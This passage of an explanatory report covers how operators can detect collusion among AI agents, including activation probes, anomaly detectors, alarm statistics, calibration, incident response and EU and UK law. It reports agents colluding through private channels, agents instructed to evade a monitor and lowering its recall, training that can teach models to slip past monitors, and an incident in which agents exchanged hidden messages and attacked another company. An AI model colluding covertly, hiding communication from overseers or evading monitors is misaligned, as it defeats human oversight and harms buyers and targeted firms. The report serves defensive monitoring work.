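| Attempts caught before the vote at a 1% false-positive rate | 6% | 86% | 19–45% |

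The free-choice probe did better than the others once the instruction was gone, so the activations seem to contain some information about the decision. But it was a much weaker alarm, and the basic version caught 19 per cent of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Adding more kinds of honest agent to its training data raised this to 45 per cent, though the researchers tried several versions and regard these results as exploratory.

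Training the probe on more examples of agents choosing to collude did not help much. Recall rose only from 10 to 14 per cent as the number of such examples increased from 160 to 674. With looser labels, recall fell slightly, from 32 per cent with 214 examples to 30 per cent with all 1,802.

The probe's worst false alarms came from honest agents that coordinated in private. Mohsin and Rahman think the probe mainly detects that an agent has agreed to something in private, whether or not the agreement is harmful. On the procurement platform, it could falsely flag the two suppliers in the open joint venture.

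### A goal without an instruction

An agent might also acquire a harmful goal during training, in which case its prompt would not reveal the goal. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned copies of a model, which means training them further on a small set of examples. They trained one version on the replies of colluders, with the secret instructions deleted, and another on the replies of honest agents that had coordinated in private. All the agents then received the same honest prompt.

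In a pilot, agents trained to have the goal voted for the worse option 96 per cent of the time, and agents without it never did. The researchers then applied their existing probes, which they had trained only on agents given written instructions.

The probe trained with refusers separated agents with the implanted goal from the honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995, and the free-choice probe did so with an AUROC of 0.93. The AUROCs were 0.99 and 0.89 on messages the agents wrote before any of them had publicly argued for the worse option. These results are good evidence that the probes detect more than the presence of an instruction.

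Both probes worked less well as alarms. At the threshold that gave a 1 per cent false-alarm rate in the main experiment, the probe trained with refusers flagged every group with the implanted goal, but also 21 per cent of groups with the honest training and 28 per cent of groups with no extra training. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14 per cent of the groups with the implanted goal. An operator would have to set new thresholds for the fine-tuned model before using either probe.

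The test also covered only ten scenarios and one fine-tuned version with the implanted goal. The probes may have detected traces of the colluders' writing style in the training data rather than a goal. The agents had also learned to push for an option that the evidence didn't support, without any motive, which may resemble sabotage more than ordinary collusion.

Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the probes mostly detect that an agent holds a collusive goal it has not rejected. This would explain why the probe trained with refusers flags both agents that have the instruction but do nothing and agents that have the goal but no instruction.

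An experiment that changed the activations supports this view. The researchers removed the pattern that the probe measures from colluders' activations as they wrote. The share of successful attempts fell from 41 to 26 per cent, whereas removing a random pattern made no such difference. The model therefore seems to use this information when it colludes, but adding the pattern to refusers did not make them collude.

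An operator who can read every prompt gains little from a probe that detects an instruction to collude, because the operator could look for the instruction directly. A probe is more useful when an outsider has slipped an instruction into material the agent reads, or when the agent picked up the goal in training. It would be most useful for detecting collusion that emerges from incentives, but the evidence for probes is weakest in that case.

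### Detecting departures from normal activity

A probe needs labelled examples of collusion, which are scarce outside experiments. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, avoid most of this need with AcMAS, a detector that learns what normal activity looks like and flags agents that depart from it. (They are not the Xu and colleagues who studied auctions.)

AcMAS averages the activations of agents that are known to be honest, after scaling each agent's activations to the same overall length. For a new agent with activations *h* and a normal average *μ*, it calculates:

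distance = 1 − cos(*h*, *μ*)

The distance is 0 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. In the main experiments, AcMAS raised an alarm when the distance exceeded 0.12. The average became reliable with about 50 honest examples, but the researchers used some known attacks to choose the threshold. The check added about 0.2 per cent to the model's response time, so it would take far less computation than having another model read every transcript.

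AcMAS caught 92 to 95 per cent of agents compromised by hidden instructions, tampered tools or false memories, with false-positive rates of 4 to 7 per cent. None of these attacks tested collusion. In each case an outsider had interfered with the agents, so unusual activations might reflect the interference rather than the agents' own decisions.

Mohsin and Rahman tested this on their committees. The AcMAS code was not public, so they wrote their own version from the published description. It separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.93, but from refusers with an AUROC of only 0.57.

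| Agents | Share flagged by the AcMAS-style detector |
|---|---|
| Colluders | 88% |
| Refusers | 85% |
| Honest agents coordinating in private | 76% |
| Ordinary honest agents | 19% |

The original might do somewhat better than this version, particularly if its developers adjusted it for committee discussions. But the problem would probably remain, because the method cannot distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones. An honest agent with an unusual assignment may look as abnormal as a colluder.

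### Who can use a probe?

All these methods need the model's activations. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* notes that developers and anyone running an open-weight model have them, but a firm that rents a model from another company rarely does. For example, OpenAI could have probed its agents in July, but Hugging Face could not have probed the agents attacking it.

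Rose and colleagues point out that a company selling access to a model can run probes even when its customers cannot. The company could in principle pass the scores on to them, but it would also need to know which agents were working or competing together. If the four salt suppliers rented the same model separately, the provider could score each agent but might not know that all four were bidding for the same contract.

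An operator that can record only some agents' activations may miss a colluding pair. In the four-score example, suppose the colluder with a score of 1.9 runs on a model whose activations the operator can't record. That leaves the other colluder's score of 2.1 and two other scores, 0.2 and −0.3. The best pair now gives 2.3/√2 = 1.63, and the three together give 2.0/√3 = 1.15. The highest score, the best pair and the total would all fail to raise an alarm at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

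## How far should an operator trust an alarm, or the absence of one?

Suppose an operator monitors 100,000 group episodes, each a task that one group of agents carries out together, and 1 in 1,000 involves collusion. The monitor has a recall of 45 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, like the best probe that Mohsin and Rahman trained on agents' free choices. It catches 45 of the 100 collusive episodes but also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about 4 per cent of its alarms are correct.

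With *p* for the base rate, *t* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is:

*pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The table shows what happens when the operator raises the threshold or adds a second test.

| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 45%, false-positive rate 1% | 45 | 999 | 4% |
| Recall still 45%, false-positive rate 0.1% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
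| Recall 24%, false-positive rate 0.1% | 24 | 100 | 19% |
| First monitor, then an independent second test | 36 | 50 | 42% |

The second row is too optimistic, because a higher threshold also misses colluders with middling scores. When Mohsin and Rahman cut the probe's false-positive rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent, its recall fell from 45 to 24 per cent, as in the third row.

The operator also has to guess the base rate of collusion. If 1 episode in 100 were collusive, 31 per cent of the first monitor's alarms would be correct, but less than half a per cent would be if the rate were 1 in 10,000.

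Published tests of monitors often obscure how many alarms would be false when attacks are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for single agents that have been compromised or behave abnormally. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test cases in these evaluations. One detector they trained had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.88, but at an attack rate of 2 per cent it would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1 per cent, only 0.4 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

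A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at a low false-positive rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports probes with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 on two benchmarks that caught only 64 and 72 per cent of cases at a target false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

The false alarm rate also depends on how closely honest behaviour resembles an attack. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged 12 per cent of ordinary honest cases and 39 per cent of honest cases that resembled attacks. The same monitor would probably raise more false alarms on a procurement platform with many open joint ventures than on one where every supplier works alone.

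### Does a second test help?

In the table's last row, the operator applies a second test to the 1,044 original alarms. This test has a recall of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, so it keeps 36 of the 45 true alarms and about 50 of the 999 false ones. That would be a big improvement, but the two tests together miss 64 of the 100 collusive episodes.

The calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, but when one test flags an honest group, another often does too. For example, two suppliers in a joint venture may have correlated bids and also exchange private messages. If the second test wrongly flagged half of the 999 groups instead of 5 per cent, about 500 false alarms would remain, and only 7 per cent of the alarms would be right.

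Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tried combining a probe with a text monitor. In his experiment, one agent repeatedly asked a second agent for a secret that the second agent's operator had told it not to share, and Raghav used the probe to predict when the second agent would give in. He set a strict threshold that interrupted about one in twenty of the episodes in which the agent never gave in. The probe alone caught 10 of 38 leaks. When a text monitor reading the same input also had to agree, the combination caught 9 at best, because the text monitor missed most leaks at such a strict threshold.

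Human reviewers may not be a strong second test either. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) asked people to judge whether an AI had sabotaged a research assignment. The reviewers thought sabotage at least 50 per cent likely in 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments, but also in 17 of 49 honest ones. If reviewers were equally accurate on the 1,044 alarms, they would confirm about 25 true alarms and 347 false ones. Collusion may be easier to recognise than sabotaged research, and reviewers might be more sceptical if they knew that most alarms were false. But an operator should measure its reviewers' accuracy before treating their agreement as confirmation.

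### What does silence mean?

The first monitor misses 55 of the 100 collusive episodes and raises no alarm in 98,901 honest ones. When there is no alarm, the probability of collusion is therefore 55 in 98,956, or about 0.06 per cent, compared with 0.10 per cent before the operator checked the monitor. The absence of an alarm is very weak evidence that the agents are honest.

Repeated silence is stronger evidence if the monitor's misses are independent. In that case, after five quiet episodes from a group that always colludes or never does, the probability of collusion would fall to about 0.005 per cent. But the monitor may miss the same groups every time because they collude in a way it can't detect. If so, the probability would stay near 0.06 per cent however long the operator waited.

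SecurityBrief New Zealand describes a monitor that OpenAI ran on its internal coding agents. Over five months, the monitor checked tens of millions of the agents' records and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it, and none at the highest level. OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is reassuring about problems that people noticed, but it doesn't show how many problems both the monitor and the employees missed. It also provides no evidence about agents outside the monitor's coverage, such as those in the research runs where the message boards later appeared.

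An operator can draw firmer conclusions when harm is visible. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) considers an operator who learns whether each episode ended in harm, and an adversary who adapts to what has happened so far. It proves an upper limit on how far the number of harmful episodes can exceed the expected number before an alarm goes off. The limit grows with the square root of the planned number of episodes, so 100 times as many episodes would allow about 10 times as much excess harm. If no alarm goes off, the operator can therefore rule out a large amount of visible harm, but not a small amount. This result would be less useful in the road salt example, because the town may never learn that it paid too much.

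### Testing many pairs

The more groups an operator tests, the more false alarms it gets. A platform with 45 agents has 45 × 44 / 2 = 990 pairs. If none of them colludes, a test with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent will flag about ten pairs in every period. If one pair does collude and the test catches it, the operator will have to find it among about eleven flagged pairs.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Testing each pair at 0.001 per cent keeps the chance of any false alarm in a period to about 1 per cent. But this makes real collusion harder to detect. Under the test that Bajari and Ye used on road contractors, a correlation of 0.3 between two firms' bids is significant at the 1 per cent level after about 70 shared auctions, but takes about 200 to be significant at the 0.001 per cent level.

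Testing the whole platform at once would avoid the correction for multiple tests, but could hide a problem that affects only a few agents. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found this when monitoring the quality of a language-model product. When quality fell slightly in one topic, separate tests with corrected thresholds detected the drop, but a monitor that pooled all topics never did.

The Bonferroni correction accounts only for false alarms that arise by chance. It does not help when honest agents are in fact alike. On Ethereum, honest bidders were so similar that the threshold had to be at least 20 times the level that chance alone would require.

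### Checking again and again

Repeated checks cause the same problem over time. An operator who runs a new test every week with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent has a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Li tested a common method that reruns a 5 per cent test on recent data whenever a new observation arrives. The method raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

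Sequential methods, such as the running value in HELIOS, allow for this. Suppose the bids of two honest salt suppliers match in half of all tenders, and the operator multiplies the value by 1.6 after each match and by 0.4 after each mismatch. The average multiplier is then 1, as the method requires. If the alarm is set to go off when the value reaches 100, the risk of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. If two colluding suppliers match in 80 per cent of tenders, the value will typically reach 100 after about 24 tenders.

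*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) explains that the false-positive guarantee also holds when an auditor uses earlier results to decide what to examine next and when to stop. But Rose and colleagues note that a sequential test generally takes longer to confirm collusion than a test whose length the operator fixes in advance.

The guarantee also depends on a correct description of honest behaviour. Two honest suppliers that both bid high in winter might match in 82 per cent of tenders, and would typically set off this alarm after about 21, sooner than the colluders would. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) found a similar failure with real forecasts, where one kind of sequential detector raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends that anyone who relies on such a guarantee also count how often the system raises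 an alarm on clean data.

The operator must also decide whether to count false alarms per call or per episode. Raghav first set his probe's threshold to flag 5 per cent of calls to the model in harmless control episodes. An episode in which the agent kept refusing typically had 23 calls. If the flags were independent, 69 per cent of such episodes would have at least one. The actual figure was 59 per cent, because flags tended to cluster in the same episodes. That rate may be tolerable if each flag only sends one call for review, but not if each flag shuts down the agent.

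### Setting a threshold on honest episodes

Operators usually choose a threshold by running the monitor on episodes they believe to be honest. In a method called conformal calibration, the operator ranks the scores of *m* honest episodes. For a false-positive rate of *α*, the threshold is the score at this position, counting from the lowest and rounding up:

(1 − *α*)(*m* + 1)

With 999 honest episodes and a target false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the operator sets the threshold at the 990th lowest score. If a new honest episode resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of 1,000 positions in the ranking. Ten of those are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 per cent.

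The usual calibration keeps false alarms to the promised rate only if new honest episodes resemble the old ones. Mohsin and Rahman wrote each of their agents' special instructions in five ways and tested the probe on wordings it had not seen in training. Honest agents with private instructions then scored higher than expected, and false alarms exceeded the promised rate.

Setting the threshold on a wording left out of the probe's training restored the guarantee on the false-positive rate. The calibration episodes were then as new to the probe as the test episodes. The actual false-positive rate was 1.0 per cent for a target of 1 per cent, and 5.6 per cent for a target of 5 per cent. An operator could do the same by leaving some prompts, customers or tasks out of the training data and using them only for calibration. But this only prepares the monitor for changes of a similar kind.

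A change of task can be harder for a detector to handle. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee votes and code review, it still ranked colluders above honest groups almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.99. But the threshold that had been set for a 1 per cent false-positive rate on the original task produced rates of 2.5 and 4.0 per cent on the new one. At 4 per cent, the deployment of 100,000 episodes would have about 4,000 false alarms instead of 999. The false-positive rate of Abbasi and colleagues' hijacking detector rose from 19 to 66 per cent when all of the agents' tools were new to it.

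Small calibration sets are another weakness. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23 independent honest cases for one benchmark. Even if a monitor raises no false alarms in 23 cases, its false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 12 per cent. The paper therefore set no threshold for a 10 per cent rate. Confirming a rate below 1 per cent would take about 300 honest cases without a false alarm.

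An operator can get more cases from live use, but some of them may involve collusion. Suppose it calibrates the monitor on 10,000 live episodes, ten of which involve undetected collusion, and sets the alarm threshold just below the ten highest scores. If the monitor works well, those could be the ten collusive episodes, and the threshold would be too high. The monitor might then raise few alarms mainly because the operator calibrated it to treat existing collusion as normal.

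### When agents know about the monitor

Das and co-authors (2026) told colluding agents that a probe was watching them. According to Rose and colleagues, the probe still ranked colluders above honest agents about as well as before, but at a fixed threshold it could catch a much smaller share of the colluders.

These results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose honest groups' scores average 0, collusive groups' scores average 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and a recall of 75 per cent. If every score falls by 1 and the threshold stays the same, the AUROC is still 0.98, but recall falls to 37 per cent.

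Mohsin and Rahman saw something similar. Recall fell from 87 to 71 per cent when they told all their agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal activity, and to 55 per cent when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor. Most of the drop was due to a general fall in scores, and resetting the threshold restored much of the lost recall.

False alarms also fell almost to zero, which could be a useful warning. In the example with average scores of 0 and 3, false alarms would drop from 999 to about 43 for the operator with 100,000 episodes. An operator who sees a sudden drop like this should check whether the scores have shifted before concluding that the agents are behaving better. Resetting the threshold will help less if only the colluders' scores have fallen.

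### Why known cases overstate recall

Researchers usually measure recall on collusion they arranged themselves or on cases already discovered. Colluders that react to the monitor may look quite different from these. Of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, only one included attackers who adapted to the detector.

A monitor's recall can fall even if no agent changes its behaviour. Suppose 50 obvious and 50 subtle groups are colluding, and the monitor has a 90 per cent chance of catching each obvious group but only a 10 per cent chance of catching each subtle one. Its overall recall is 50 per cent. If the operator stops every group the monitor catches, about 5 obvious and 45 subtle groups remain, and recall on those is only 18 per cent.

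Training against a monitor can have the same effect on a model, and the risk extends beyond monitors of the chain of thought. The alarms will stop whether the model has stopped colluding or has learned to collude in ways the monitor misses. To tell which happened, the developer needs a monitor it did not use in the training. Mohsin and Rahman did not test agents trained to defeat their probe.

An observer who can't see inside the agents also faces the limit that Ghanem established, under which recall can exceed the false-positive rate by no more than *δ*. Ghanem limits *δ* in turn, using a quantity called relative entropy, *ε*, which measures how far collusion changes the observer's records and is zero if it changes nothing:

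*δ* ≤ √(*ε*/2)

If *ε* is 0.005, recall can exceed the false-positive rate by at most 5 percentage points. If the observer sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages, and the messages are independent, the maximum falls to 2.5 points. As *ε* approaches zero, the best possible test gets closer to chance.

Ghanem argues that this happens below some rate of hidden communication, but doesn't establish what that rate is for real agents. A longer record can also help. If each of 100 independent decisions contributes an *ε* of 0.005, the total is 0.5 and the maximum advantage rises from 5 to 50 percentage points. But a longer record will not help if collusion leaves no trace in it.

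### How much does each kind of evidence lose?

The evidence on adaptation is uneven.

| Evidence | Effect of adaptation | Who or what adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | The test stopped flagging Japanese construction firms, although their bid levels did not change significantly | Firms that had received a letter explaining the test |
| Screens of agents' actions | Recall of one hijacking detector fell from 77 to 3 per cent | Nobody; Abbasi and colleagues altered one feature of the recorded attacks |
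| Counterfactual tests | Not measured in Cahyono's or Lee's experiments | – |
| Communication audits | Fragile under training pressure, according to research that Rose and colleagues cite without giving a figure | Models in training |
| Activation probes | Recall fell from 87 to 71 per cent, then to 55 per cent | Agents that knew about the monitor, then colluders also told to evade it |

Probes have the smallest measured losses, but they were also tested under the weakest pressure. The agents had only a prompt telling them to evade the probe, while the Japanese firms had an explanation of the test and a strong financial reason to avoid an investigation. Abbasi and colleagues did not check whether the altered attacks would still have worked, so the drop they measured may be larger than a real attacker could achieve.

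Communication audits are probably the easiest for agents to weaken, since agents can write less about what they are doing. Agents may find counterfactual tests harder to prepare for if they don't know which condition the operator will change, but they may still behave better than usual if they recognise a replay.

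## What should an operator set up, and what should follow an alarm?

Most of the setup has to happen before the first alarm, because an operator can't replay a session that wasn't saved and will struggle to tell which agent wrote a message if they all shared a login.

### An order of work

An operator can build up its monitoring in this order:

1. Give every agent its own login, and record who owns the agent, which model and prompt it runs and which agent started it. Many of OpenAI's agents shared one login for the package server, so the login could not show who had left a message.
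2. Store records where the agents cannot change them. Idowu and colleagues recommend logging messages with their times and routes, actions such as bids and calls to software, and every use of shared memory. Saving the agents' full state at intervals makes replays possible.
3. List every service that one agent can write to and another can read, including duplicates. On 17 June, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on a second copy of the package server.
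4. Run the system with agents that cannot contact one another, to learn how alike honest agents are. Repeat this after each change of model or prompt.
5. Apply cheap screens to all the agents, in groups as well as singly.
6. Use replays, close reading or probes on the groups that the screens flag, and on a small random sample of the rest.

Operators also have to keep the records for a long time. The earliest file that OpenAI traced to agents on its package server dates from 20 April, three months before the company connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. An operator that kept logs for only 30 days would have lost it by then.

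Cheap screens come first because thorough checks are expensive. The outside investigation of the July attack spent about $300 per transcript. At that price, the operator with 100,000 group episodes, whose first monitor raised 1,044 alarms, would spend $30 million to read every episode closely, or about $400,000 to read the flagged episodes and 300 random others. The random sample would have only a 15 per cent chance of including any of the 55 collusive episodes that the monitor missed, so it is better at revealing common failures than rare ones. Random audits also make it harder for agents to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

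Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writes that every monitoring protocol he knows of tracks individual agents, and so fails when agents divide a harmful task among themselves. He would also prefer monitors that use a different model family from the agents. Something that makes many copies of a model misbehave at once might also affect a monitor built on that model.

The work differs with the operator's position.

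| | Laboratory | Firm using a model through an interface | Platform hosting other firms' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A login for each agent in each run | A login for each agent, with the provider's model version | A register of agents and the firms that control them |
| Honest baseline | Isolated copies of the same agents | The same, run over the same period as the real agents | Past records, after grouping agents with one owner |
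| First check | Screens, plus a monitor that reads reasoning | Screens, plus a monitor that reads messages | Screens across all firms |
| Closer check | Replays and probes | Replays with fresh copies | Changes to the platform's rules, or records requested from firms |
| What it can stop | Any run | Its own agents | Access to the platform |

A platform can partly make up for its limited access by setting conditions of entry. The salt procurement platform could require suppliers to register their agents, keep transcripts for a year and replay a disputed tender on request. A firm that rents its model could ask the provider to give notice before changing the model.

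### What carries over from human cartels

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures that people use against collusion into five groups and propose counterparts for AI agents. Their mapping is conceptual, and they did not test the measures.

| Measure | Example among firms | Counterpart for agents | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | Lower rewards, fewer tools, or exclusion | A restarted copy has no record |
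| Leniency | The truck maker MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Immunity for the first agent to report | False reports |
| Monitoring and audits | Regulators screen bids in electricity markets | Continuous logs and random audits | Honest agents may act alike |
| Market design | Container shipping lines agreed to stop announcing future prices | Less information about rivals, changing partners | Legitimate cooperation suffers too |
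| Governance | Bidders certify that they set their bids independently | Separate teams for performance and oversight, gradual rollout | Too many interactions for people to review |

A fine deters collusion only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose collusion earns a firm an extra £10,000 per episode and the platform's monitor catches 45 per cent of collusive episodes. The fine must be more than £10,000 / 0.45, or about £22,200. If the platform fined firms on the alarm alone, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would cost an honest firm an average of £222 per episode. Waiting for a second test would protect honest firms better, but if the two tests together caught only 36 per cent of collusive episodes, the fine would have to rise to about £27,800.

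Operators can also build a penalty into how a program learns. In a simulation that Idowu and colleagues describe, Chica, Guo and Lerman penalised pricing programs for charging more than the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. But a penalty for high prices also punishes an honest seller with high costs, and a penalty for setting off a monitor may only teach agents to evade it.

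Fines work on firms partly because a firm expects to exist next year. But an agent's owner can easily copy, slightly alter or restart it, and nobody has settled how much a model must change before it counts as a different agent. The platform's simplest answer is to penalise the firm that registered the agent. It could also put every new agent on probation, limited to small contracts, so that an owner gains nothing by restarting one.

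But probation discourages honest newcomers too, and new entrants can break up a cartel. Idowu and colleagues give the example of three French mobile operators that had avoided offering low-cost plans. When a fourth entered the market in 2012, the three had to launch cheap brands of their own.

Leniency is harder to transfer to AI agents, because it works on human cartels by making each member fear that another will confess first. In the July attack, no agent alerted a human, and agents that have drifted into collusion may not recognize it as wrong. Rewards for reporting could also encourage agents to accuse rivals falsely, or to take turns colluding and confessing.

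Idowu and colleagues also describe a proposal by Banerjee that doesn't require a confession. The platform promises to top up the revenue of the first agent that cuts its price, but only if the others cut theirs to punish it. In theory, the promise is enough to break the cartel, and the platform never has to pay. The promise would probably do less against the language-model sellers in Lee's experiments, because they seldom retaliated.

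Market design looks more promising for a platform, because it can work without identifying any colluders. The salt platform could use sealed bids, delay the publication of losing bids and hide which suppliers are competing for a contract. It should still keep full records so that it can run its screens. Open tender data helps outsiders spot corruption, so delaying publication would also make that harder.

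### When an alarm goes off

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted new rules for alerts from the monitors that read its agents' reasoning. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

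Under the rule on pausing, staff now need a reason to let a run continue, rather than a reason to stop it. But the rule depends on what counts as a false alert. In June, staff correctly traced an alert to an evaluation and let the run continue. Someone could still mistake that kind of explanation for proof that nothing was wrong. An alert should count as false only if the activity did not happen or the agents had permission for it.

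OpenAI is also defining severity levels, which will cover unauthorised coordination between agents, and clarifying who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. Smaller firms need something similar. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that a firm should have a trigger for intervening, a route for escalation and a named reviewer with the authority to decide, and that an organisational chart is not enough.

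Whether to pause depends on more than the chance that the alarm is right. Let *p* be that chance, *L* the extra harm from waiting if the agents are colluding, and *C* the cost of pausing honest agents. Pausing is better on average if:

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Suppose 4 per cent of alarms are correct and a needless pause costs £2,000. If waiting would allow another £200,000 of harm, the expected cost of waiting is £8,000 and the expected cost of a needless pause is £1,920. The operator should pause, even though the alarm is probably false. If waiting would allow only £20,000 of harm, the expected cost of waiting is £800, so it would be better to run a second test first. If that test also raises an alarm and the chance of collusion rises to 42 per cent, the operator should pause.

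The harm from pausing needlessly or responding late varies a lot between deployments. A needless pause in a laboratory's test run mostly wastes computing time, while agents that are attacking another company can do serious damage within hours. In the salt auction, the town loses nothing until it awards the contract, so the platform may have days to investigate. But if the platform suspends all four suppliers just before a snowstorm, the town may get no salt, so the platform should have a way for people to submit bids instead.

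An operator can also take steps short of a pause, such as closing a channel or requiring a person to approve each action. Idowu and colleagues suggest more scrutiny after a weak signal, restricted communication after a stronger one, and sanctions only when confidence is high. Requiring high confidence is sensible for sanctions, but a temporary pause is easier to undo, and a weak signal can justify one if the possible harm is large enough.

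Before changing anything, responders should copy the agents' state and the contents of any shared service. Wiping the agents' memory may end the collusion, but it destroys evidence of how the collusion began. On 5 July, OpenAI preserved the package server's storage when it took the server offline.

To stop every agent, an operator also needs to know where all the copies are. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack had stopped. They then found another version in light use and shut it down on 29 July. When agents return, restarting a few first is safer, with a check on whether they find a new way to communicate, as OpenAI's agents did after the July repairs.

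### Hearing from outsiders and telling them

Outsiders may notice a problem before the operator does, as the German wiki's administrator probably did. An operator can find out sooner by publishing a contact address for complaints and having its agents give that address when they use other people's sites. Somebody with the authority to pause the agents should read the messages. A rival could send a false complaint to get an agent suspended, so the operator should check each complaint against its own logs. This should take only minutes if the complaint includes times and account names.

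Operators shouldn't wait for a full explanation before warning people who may have been harmed. They can start by exchanging a few details, and share transcripts only if they need to. OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations by comparing a few such details, including stolen credentials, a server name and an account on an outside storage service.

Sharing more can be illegal when the operators compete. The CMA tells firms not to share competitively sensitive information with rivals, directly or through a consultant or software provider. It defines this as information that reduces uncertainty in the market and could influence a competitor's strategy. If the four salt suppliers pooled their agents' planned bids to look for collusion, the pooling could itself break competition law.

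It is safer for the platform or an independent auditor to collect the data and tell each supplier only whether its agent needs investigation, because even a report that one supplier's bids closely follow another's could help the two coordinate. Before sharing transcripts, an operator should also check that data-protection law allows it to transfer any personal details in them.

### Legal duties in the EU and the UK

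Most of the monitoring duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, which use it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for classifying high-risk systems and the main duties attached to them.

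| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Monitor it, suspend its use if it may present a risk, and keep logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Monitor it after release and report serious incidents | In practice, the same dates |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Report serious incidents without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |

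According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must tell the provider and the authorities about risks. When they identify a serious incident, they must inform the provider first. Data-protection law can change how long they may keep logs.

According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of when they or the deployer become aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which is another reason to copy the agents' state early.

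The Omnibus does not list this reporting duty among the rules it postpones. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect until the classification rules apply. Deployers should also have an emergency contact at the provider. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, if the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer.

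The duty to report already applies to the most capable general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

None of these rules mentions collusion between agents. The closest one, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, requires a provider's monitoring to analyze, where relevant, how its system interacts with other AI systems. An agent that bids for salt contracts would probably not count as high-risk, so competition law would matter more.

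The UK's position is clearest on consumer law. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells firms they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) adds that this holds even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

Responsibility for collusion is less simple. The UK's ban covers agreements and "concerted practices", so it is unclear whether it covers agents that learned to keep prices high just by watching one another. But a firm can break the law by using a shared pricing tool if it could reasonably expect the tool to draw on a rival's confidential data, even if nobody told the firm that it did. In its March 2026 advice on collusion, the CMA suggests that firms may need to audit the data their pricing tools use, test how language models respond to differently worded prompts, and explicitly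 forbid collusion in the models' instructions. Fines can reach 10 per cent of annual turnover, and directors can be disqualified.

A firm that finds its own agents colluding may be able to apply for leniency, which the CMA now extends to cases where firms exchange sensitive information through a shared algorithm. The CMA also pays up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, including algorithmic ones, so if a firm ignores an alarm, someone else may report the collusion first.
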